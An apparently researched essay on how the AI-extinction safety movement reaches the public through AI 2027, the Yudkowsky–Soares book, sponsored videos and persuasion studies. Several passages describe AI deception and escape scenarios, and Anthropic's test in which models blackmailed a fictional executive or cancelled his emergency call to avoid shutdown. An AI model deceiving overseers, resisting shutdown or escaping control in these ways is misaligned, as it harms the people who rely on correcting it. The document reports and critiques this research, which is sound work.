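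The industry had already done worse in Congress. In 2025 technology companies and their allies pushed for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed the proposal as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after objections from governors, child-safety groups, country musicians and populists in both parties. The AI safety movement also opposed it, but few senators gave extinction as their reason. A difference in spending can't plausibly explain the vote, because the side with more money got almost no votes.

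SB 1047 is the strongest evidence for the power of industry money, since the companies lost in the legislature but Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill. But Newsom had other reasons to listen to them, including the income tax California collects from technology workers and the opposition of senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. The industry's victory was also partial and lasted a year. Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, and Public First backed him through a committee funded partly by Garry Tan, whose company Y Combinator had campaigned against SB 1047. Tan's support suggests that donors' views on extinction don't always determine whom they fund.

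Money seems to have mattered most when the public was paying little attention, such as when RAND drafted parts of an order or a fellow joined a senator's staff. It helped both sides less once many voters had formed an opinion. In November 2026, by Giella's count, voters passed 46 of 47 local and state measures to restrict data centres, against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world. Sanders told the Senate that the results were "an unmistakable message" and asked for his ban on superintelligence, though the campaigns against data centres had mostly been about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

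## The book, the paid videos and the documentary

For most of its history, the AI safety movement spent its money on reaching influential people, such as officials, researchers and the staff of AI companies. In 2025 part of the movement turned to the general public. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of an April 2026 Washington Post report, describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips came to learn how to tell their viewers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later launched the non-profit Palisade Research, told them there was now plenty of research on how AI can evade human control, but too few people to explain it to the public.

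The movement disagreed about how blunt to be. In *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes two camps that each believe their own style is also better publicity. Incrementalists want to sound moderate so that academics and officials will keep listening. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, thinks the public is sick of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if somebody made the case plainly.

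### A forecast told as a story

In April 2025 a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might escape human control. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a blog post in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, someone who missed the date on the 2021 post could take it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Alexander helped to edit *AI 2027*, so this praise comes from a collaborator. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the 2021 post, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute.

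In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to build the next one. Chinese spies steal one of the systems. In autumn 2027 the staff find signs that the newest, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The reader can then choose between two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with enormous power.

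Dates and named characters make the scenario easy to picture, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true as a whole. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that it was "just one of many possible futures" and would be wrong in various ways. Inference Magazine's article *AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win converts.

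AI 2027 has done better as a forecast than some early critics expected. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that studied its models before publication, thought they underestimated research bottlenecks and the chance of government intervention. A year later, the company found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. The authors' estimates of when AI would automate coding moved later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026. None of this tests the ending, the part about extinction.

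Vice-President JD Vance soon read the scenario, telling the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in an interview, "I actually read the paper". *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, complains that people broadly took the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests the complaint has some merit. He had read a story in which racing kills everyone, but when Douthat asked about pausing AI development, he still worried that China would not pause too. Senators were still interested a year later, when, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

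Far more people watched *AI 2027* as a video than read it. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, filmed a version with a professional crew and a former actor, Aric Floyd, as presenter. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, the charity puts the cost at about $160,000, including staff time, for 1.4 million hours of viewing. That comes to 11 cents an hour. The average view lasted nine and a half minutes, or 29% of the video. The team credits much of the video's success to its story form, cinematic look and emotional ending. It also kept testing new titles and thumbnails after the launch, which it calls crucial.

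The video left out some of the scenario's uncertainty. A commenter on the retrospective objected that viewers aren't told how much the forecast depends on its authors' guesses, or that critics think the authors' modelling choices largely determined the result in advance. Another critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the video did not make an argument. Most viewers seem not to have minded, since 97% of those who rated it gave it a thumbs up. When another commenter asked what this was meant to achieve, the charity replied that it had no final measure of success yet and didn't know how much impact it was having.

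### A title that states the whole claim

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put the strong form of the extinction claim on its cover. The 272-page book for general readers came out on 16 September 2025. Soares is MIRI's president, and the book was the clearest test yet of the institute's strategy of stating its views bluntly.

Many chapters open with a short parable, and the middle of the book tells one long story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes its makers' control by copying itself, gets people to work for it unknowingly, and causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Eventually they die too. Yudkowsky and Soares say they invented the details and are predicting only the outcome, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them.

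That defence annoys critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that arguments of this kind rest on stories and analogies that no evidence could refute. They are hardly neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and their essay begins by saying their critics think the company will destroy the world. They have a point about extinction itself, which nobody can test by experiment. But people can test other steps in the argument, such as whether training gives AI systems aims that their makers did not intend. A great many videos draw on experiments on those steps.

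The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list of combined print and e-book non-fiction and eighth among hardcovers, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A reader there wondered what this meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon. The list compares sales over a single week, and several thousand copies can be enough to get on it. Preorders help because they usually count towards the first week. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity urged effective altruists to buy early. Most authors ask their friends to do the same, but such requests make the ranking a poor guide to how many strangers wanted the book.

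Still, a place on the list and praise from respectable people gave journalists a reason to cover the book. Yudkowsky and Soares's website for it lists mentions in outlets as different as NPR and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the book "sober but highly readable", and The New Yorker and The Guardian put it among their best books of 2025. In 2023, by contrast, people in the White House press room had laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours also released a film about the book. *New Video* (2026), the charity's announcement, thanks Congressman Bill Foster for an interview, and a commenter mentions that Floyd had questioned Soares for five hours.

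### A father-to-be asks around

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its distributor, Focus Features, presented it as the work of Academy Award-winning filmmakers behind *Navalny* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father. In the film, he talks about his fear for the child with people who expect AI to bring catastrophe, people who expect it to bring great benefits, and the heads of AI companies.

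The film presents the risk of extinction through a father who wants to know whether his child will grow up, which is easier to feel something about than a probability. RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* quotes a line about people working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the Sundance audience half laughing and half gasping when Sam Altman told Roher that he wasn't scared and was expecting a child himself. Yudkowsky's TIME article and Ian Hogarth's essay on God-like AI had already used a child in the same way. Mentioning a child conveys how much is at stake but gives no evidence of how likely the danger is. The RogerEbert.com reviewer most liked that the film starts a conversation rather than drawing conclusions.

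Few people paid to see it. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* gives its domestic box office as $1,271,825, about half of it from the first weekend. At roughly $12 a ticket,

$1,271,825 ÷ $12 ≈ 106,000 people.

The trailer, in which Ladish features prominently, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, about 55 for every ticket sold.

### How creators are recruited and paid

ControlAI, the London group that lobbies legislators, has the clearest reason to pay other people to speak for it. The videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. "There's this massive awareness gap with the public," Andrea Miotti, the group's head, told the Post.

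The counts below are from the Post's report, except for 80,000 Hours' own figures and the estimate of ticket sales.

| Video or film | Audience |
| --- | --- |
| Drew Spartz's video on an Anthropic experiment | 10 million views |
| 80,000 Hours on *AI 2027* | 8.9 million views |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million views |
| 80,000 Hours on MechaHitler, the name Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave itself | 2.7 million views |
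| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million views |
| Another paid ControlAI collaboration | 1.6 million views |
| *The AI Doc* in cinemas | about 106,000 tickets |
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025–26 | about 8,000 views |

These audience figures are large for a subject once discussed mainly on web forums, but they are worldwide and include people who left after a minute. Americans' concern about AI ending the human race hardly changed between YouGov's polls of June 2025 and April 2026, although the book and the most popular videos came out in between.

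The Frame Fellowship, whose closing event the Post attended, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. During that time, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society. The rule does not mention extinction, so videos about AI's effects on office work would satisfy it. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT and whose audience is about 70% women, mostly covers jobs.

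The Future of Life Institute runs what it calls a digital media accelerator, which had funded 30 projects in about a year. Its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. Organisers look for science educators and people who already post about AI. They have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, among others.

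Video looks cheap to these funders. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a similar programme, calls it "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" and claims two hours of attention for every dollar. The most careful attempt at such a sum is by Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment.

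The audience factor is 1 for an average person and could be as high as a billion for the president of the United States. Fidelity measures how important the message is and how well it comes across, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, one of the first AI safety YouTubers. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear.

Suppose that a million people start a 12-minute video and watch a third of it on average, for a total of 4 million minutes. If the audience is ordinary and the funder scores fidelity and alignment at 0.5 each, that comes to a million adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, the funder bought 200 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch found that good channels provide between 150 and 300 per dollar, while Super Bowl advertisements would provide about 24.

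One creator replied that Abramovitch had his viewing figures wrong by a factor of ten, and that some podcasts on the list had bought part of their audience with advertising. A deeper problem is that none of the formula's factors measures accuracy, so a caveat that makes a video more accurate but duller lowers its score unless the funder cares about that caveat. The formula also counts a minute of viewing the same whether or not the viewer believed any of it.

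Some of the money can be traced to familiar donors. Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, told Abramovitch it had spent about $4.4 million. He had found $2.8 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and another $400,000 from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He told the creators in Berkeley about a video of his that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail he said was buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video became a hit.

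In the experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers gave 16 leading models a job at an imaginary company. Each model learned from the company's email that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, made clear that the scenarios were fictional. In a more extreme version, which Lawfare describes, the model monitored the company's emergency alerts and could cancel them. Kyle got stuck in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and an automatic call for help went through the model. Several models cancelled the call, knowing that he would die, according to Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*.

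Spartz drew the murder from a test in which models chose an action that they expected to kill a fictional man. According to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), the video opens with the claim that an AI model "literally tried to murder a company employee". Viewers later hear that this was a test. Such a test can teach researchers a lot, but the word "literally" is wrong because there was no employee to kill.

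The old title was no better. The video's list of references is headed *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, but the target was an imaginary executive, not a researcher. The list also shows that the line about murder was already in the video, 16 seconds in. Its source was a Newsweek article, so the detail was not deeply buried. Spartz apparently already had the murder material when he put blackmail in the title.

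The video's description of the method is more misleading than either title. It tells viewers that the prompts were "totally neutral" and that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail. Yet Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* quotes the researchers describing how they kept the model from "having an easy way out". Removing easy ways out is a sensible way to test whether a model has any limit it won't cross. But it can't show how often a model would do harm if it could simply object, which viewers need to know to judge how worried to be. The video also says that the "godfathers of AI" endorse the results, but for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio it cites only talks that it dates to 2024, the year before the experiment.

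Other parts of the video are accurate and alarming. After researchers told Claude Opus not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time, down from 96%. A title about that result would have been fairer but would probably have drawn few viewers. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

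### What viewers know about the sponsor

ControlAI's partnerships are mostly public. *RA x ControlAI video*, the announcement of a film with Rational Animations, says that Miotti worked on the script and that ControlAI gave extensive feedback. The SciShow episode, "We've Lost Control of AI", sent its viewers to ControlAI's campaign page.

Hank Green, an author and one of YouTube's best-known science educators, presented the video. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a hostile essay, argues that this was more than sponsorship because ControlAI had paid for the whole video, not just a break in the middle of one. The essay also says that Green read out the 2023 extinction statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". If so, viewers heard a milder claim than the one the experts had signed, and saw the stronger one only if they clicked through.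 The essay wrongly says that Nobel laureates signed some other document. Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement and won Nobel prizes in 2024.

Green does not seem to believe the claim himself. He told the Post, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", but added that he was a very optimistic person and took all the views seriously. He has also interviewed Soares, Bernie Sanders and critics of AI hype on his own channel without payment. A science programme can reasonably explain an idea that its presenter doubts, but many people watch Green because they trust his judgement, and they can't learn from a label naming the sponsor that he leans the other way. ControlAI got an elite cue from someone who would not have given it unprompted.

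The AI industry's campaign was much less open. In spring 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 for a video about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, which draws on reporting by Taylor Lorenz in WIRED. The client was Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. It wanted women with left-leaning audiences, and supplied sample scripts about China taking American jobs, one ending "I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* calls the campaign secret. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, criticises it more harshly.

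At that price, the Future of Life Institute's monthly budget would buy 20 videos, so the two sides pay roughly similar amounts. But viewers can look up who paid for ControlAI's message, whereas a mother watching a lifestyle video about Chinese AI had no reason to think anyone had paid for it. The AI safety side doesn't always disclose its payments either. Public First Action, for example, hid one in Colorado.

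### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In spring 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and others in the industry blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The Post, which disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI, reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

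If the account is genuine, the suspect knew the book's argument. That is some evidence for Lehane's charge, but it doesn't establish a motive or show what the suspect would have done without the book. The book contains no call to attack people. Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a treaty, with air strikes if necessary, and has said that violence by individuals would be wrong and wouldn't work. Such violence doesn't follow from his argument either, since other companies would keep building superintelligence whatever happened to one executive.

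A more serious version of the charge is that people who sincerely think a few men are about to kill their children may decide without incitement that violence is justified, whatever the authors advise. Someone probably will eventually. But the same is true of any warning about a deadly danger that identifiable people are causing, including the true ones. Such warnings should therefore be accurate and say what readers can lawfully do, and "literally tried to murder" is not accurate. Such violence is also very rare compared with the number of people who hold the belief. The 17% in the Politico poll who thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity represent about 45 million American adults.

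Some of the violent talk online may not have come from believers. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reports that Lorenz and the researcher Tyler Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted the same kind of violent rhetoric that people had blamed for the attack. Leading the Future had earlier blamed an outside vendor when reporters caught its allies using a platform for online influence. Nothing suggests that the alleged attacker ever saw John Doomer's posts, but an anonymous account is weak evidence of what the AI safety movement preaches unless it is known who runs it.

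## Experiments on whether the message persuades

A few researchers have tested directly whether the movement's publicity changes what people believe, which audience figures can't show. Some asked people for their opinions before and after they encountered the argument, and others showed it to people chosen at random. Most found that people rated the danger somewhat higher straight afterwards, but they did not check weeks later whether the change had lasted.

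### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

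*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys of the audience at the start and end of the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the average estimate among the 89 who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

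The paper's summary instead reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the talk sound three times as persuasive. Most of the audience did not change their answers, but the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, so a few people moving to a higher range were enough to raise it by 20 points.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change |
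| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The pattern is neat, but the last group's fall comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the counterarguments, but they call the evidence weak. Experts may also have heard nothing new. In addition, people were asked about their familiarity only at the end of the evening, when someone who found the talk a revelation might well have decided they had known only "a little" before.

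Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and six went down. The paper compares two hypotheses: that changes go up 29 times in 35, and that they are as likely to go down as up. The first makes the result more probable by a factor of

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700.

That is strong evidence that something raised the answers. It could have been persuasion, or politeness towards a speaker who was still in the room, although anonymity should have reduced the pressure to agree with him. There was no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a lecture on something else. The speaker also co-wrote the paper, so he shared responsibility for how it worded the questions and presented the answers.

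The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked the same question in 2024. Another 40 people at the talk completed only the first survey, so the results exclude anyone who left early because they were unconvinced. The study shows that an hour of argument can raise the risk estimates of people who were interested enough to attend and who already put the risk at about one in two on average.

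### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, tested the message on people who had not sought the subject out. In December 2022 it recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read or watched one of ten articles or videos about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

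The Observatory also asked people to list likely causes of extinction before and after they read or watched something about AI causing it. On average, 40% added AI to the list or moved it higher. This is partly a memory test, since they had just seen the material, and they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven newer items, each shown to 50 people. Yudkowsky's TIME article, which discussed bombing data centres, raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. Interviews on CNN and CNBC raised it by nine. A Fox News video about the White House's response to such fears raised it by about eight, but the median hardly moved, so a few viewers probably changed their estimates a lot. Another TIME article, co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised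 it by only about four points.

With 50 people per item, this ranking may be mostly luck. Suppose that individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between two items would then be

20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points,

and the margin of error about eight, which is larger than the seven-point gap between the best item and the worst. The Observatory thinks trusted outlets persuade better, which would fit the idea that people rely on elite cues. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or TIME when they were shown it, against 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But Prolific's users lean liberal, as a commenter on the study pointed out, and a more conservative sample might have reversed the order.

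The share who said AI laboratories should pause for six months also rose, from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause rose from 22% to 35%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory. In YouGov's randomised poll on the same proposal that month, the open letter's argument raised support by only four points. An article or video is more persuasive than a sentence in a questionnaire, which may explain much of the difference. Asking the same person twice probably explains some of the rest.

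### Randomised tests

Comparing people who saw the message with similar people who did not removes much of the doubt about whether it persuades. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three such experiments. They ran them between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans and some Britons. One randomly chosen group read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about harms AI is already causing, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

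The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The correction matters because, with 69 preregistered hypotheses, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

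Five headlines are much less exposure than an evening with Soares, but they are closer to what most people come across. A real effect of this size could matter if it lasted and built up over years of news. If it faded within a day, the news would have to keep repeating the warning just to keep opinion where it was. YouGov's flat poll results up to April 2026 are more consistent with an effect that fades.

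AI experts have proved harder to persuade. As part of the 2024–25 survey described earlier, Field randomly assigned them one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by the engineer Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per reading, so the change could have been due to chance. Participants responded best to Russell's excerpt. One participant dismissed their reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

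Most of Field's experts knew little about AI safety. Newcomers to the argument changed their views the most in the Harvard results, so by that pattern these experts should have been the easiest to persuade. Perhaps people who build these systems trust their own understanding of them enough to resist a short reading. The Harvard newcomers, unlike Field's experts, had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title.

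A change of belief may not lead to a change of behaviour either. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports a randomised experiment on a milder danger, in which researchers told some of 993 respondents that unrestricted AI use could erode quantitative skills. Those respondents switched from expecting AI to help such skills to expecting it to harm them, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations. Their support for collective restrictions rose, but their demand for AI tools did not change. If warnings about extinction work in the same way, people would keep using chatbots while telling pollsters that the government should act, which is roughly what Americans do.

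### Which message people choose

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants the public to press for action on AI risk, compared messages about extinction with messages on other subjects (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). It wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages. From each set they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. A message scored zero if people picked it as most likely and least likely equally often.

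Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did poorly, though one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth.

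This method forces people to choose, so it separates messages that they would all rate "important" on an ordinary scale. But some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The method also relies on people to say which message would move them, which they don't always judge well, and nobody in the test had to sign anything. This may matter here, because people in Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a reason to contact a politician.

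The paper offers three psychological explanations for why extinction messages failed. The first is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing views and push the subject away. This fits the test badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and the focus groups who responded strongly to the children theme kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. People in the other experiments didn't push the subject away either, and on average became slightly more worried.

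Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to pay one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on, without realising that the last square alone will cost

2⁶³ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ grains.

People who make the same mistake about AI will find a scenario like *AI 2027* unrealistic, which could explain why they see no hurry. The mistake explains less well why they don't respond to a warning that gives no date, such as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

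The last explanation is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember and engage with information they can connect to their own lives. Most people have a job or a child they worry about, but nobody has lived through a machine takeover. This explanation fits the ranking best of the three, although hardly any respondents can have had personal experience of weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they inferred all three explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI.

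They also looked at Google searches. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and the Bletchley Park summit made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher when newspapers reported the deaths of a Belgian man in April 2023, Setzer in October 2024 and Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the reports of Raine's death, then rose too. This is some evidence that his death did more to interest people in regulation than three years of warnings about human extinction. But few people worried about extinction would search for exactly "AI extinction", and searches follow the news, so they are a better measure of curiosity than of belief.

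### Whether 2026 overturned the forecast

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that building a popular movement specifically around catastrophic risk would probably be "difficult, or even counterproductive". They advised campaigners to begin with jobs, relationships and children. Pressure over those issues could produce independent audits, safety tests before release and rules on liability, which would also help against larger dangers. Critics of effective altruism's recruiting might recognise this approach, since it attracts people with one concern partly to address another, although in this case the same audit could serve both.

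The best evidence against the forecast comes from the Observatory, which has kept asking Americans to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without offering a list. AI, robots and computers all count. The share who named one of them was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025, as the Existential Risk Observatory reported at the time. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it reached 34% after the summer of 2026, when several AI systems had escaped their developers' control. With about 300 people in each survey, the margin of error on the latest rise is

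1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300 + 0.24 × 0.76/300) ≈ 7 points,

so chance alone is unlikely to account for ten.

"Aware" is the wrong word for what this measures, as a reader on LessWrong objected, because someone can know the claim and still think nuclear war, an asteroid and a pandemic are likelier. The Observatory itself calls the method rough and says the 34% means little by itself. The trend may also be steeper than the national one, because the participants again come from Prolific and the national rise in fear was among liberals. Still, the question avoids the main fault of most polls because it does not suggest an answer for people to agree with.

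Extinction by AI now comes to mind much more easily than it did when the Seismic Foundation ran its test. But the forecast was about getting people to act, and on that it has held up better. The AI issue that voters turned out for in November 2026 was data centres, not extinction, and Bernie Sanders had started with jobs and moved on to extinction, much as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. There is less support for their claim that talking about extinction is "counterproductive". ControlAI won over more than a hundred British legislators by talking about extinction from the start, and nothing in these experiments suggests that hearing about it makes people less willing to regulate AI.

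### The charge of distraction

Many critics worry more about the message distracting people from AI's present harms than about whether it persuades them. In June 2023, Nature's editors called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical paper, quotes this line and disagrees with the editors. Lennard made the same criticism as the editors in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept in September 2026. She found it suspicious that executives were warning of the apocalypse just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Whatever they sincerely believed, she wrote, such talk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms.

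The argument is that talk of extinction takes up some of the limited attention, time and money that the public, lawmakers and donors would otherwise spend on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or benefits. People whom AI is hurting now would therefore get less help.

The third step is the doubtful one, because the attention might have come from elsewhere, or talk of extinction might have drawn people to the subject of AI, where they then learned about its other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether extinction talk caused the effects that critics blame on it, such as hype and investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper grants that a warning could distract people if it were abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly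 played down present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this charge. If it were right, people who had just read about extinction would have rated immediate harms as less serious than the control group did. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Rating | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | May 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons | June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
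| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure supports the critics. In May, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, though the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051 after correction). The result did not recur in the larger experiment three weeks later. Based on the figures published for that experiment, the true effect probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a large distraction effect on this measure is unlikely. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

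Participants rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate ones. This is hard to understand if they were picturing everyone dead. Some may have used the scale loosely.

A bigger limitation is that participants didn't have to choose between harms and could give both bias and extinction a nine. The questionnaire also brought up bias, whereas in ordinary life a distraction would work by keeping the subject from coming up. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the harms, which is a closer test of competition for attention, but their article reports only the separate ratings in detail.

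Supporters of the extinction claim have overstated the study's findings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

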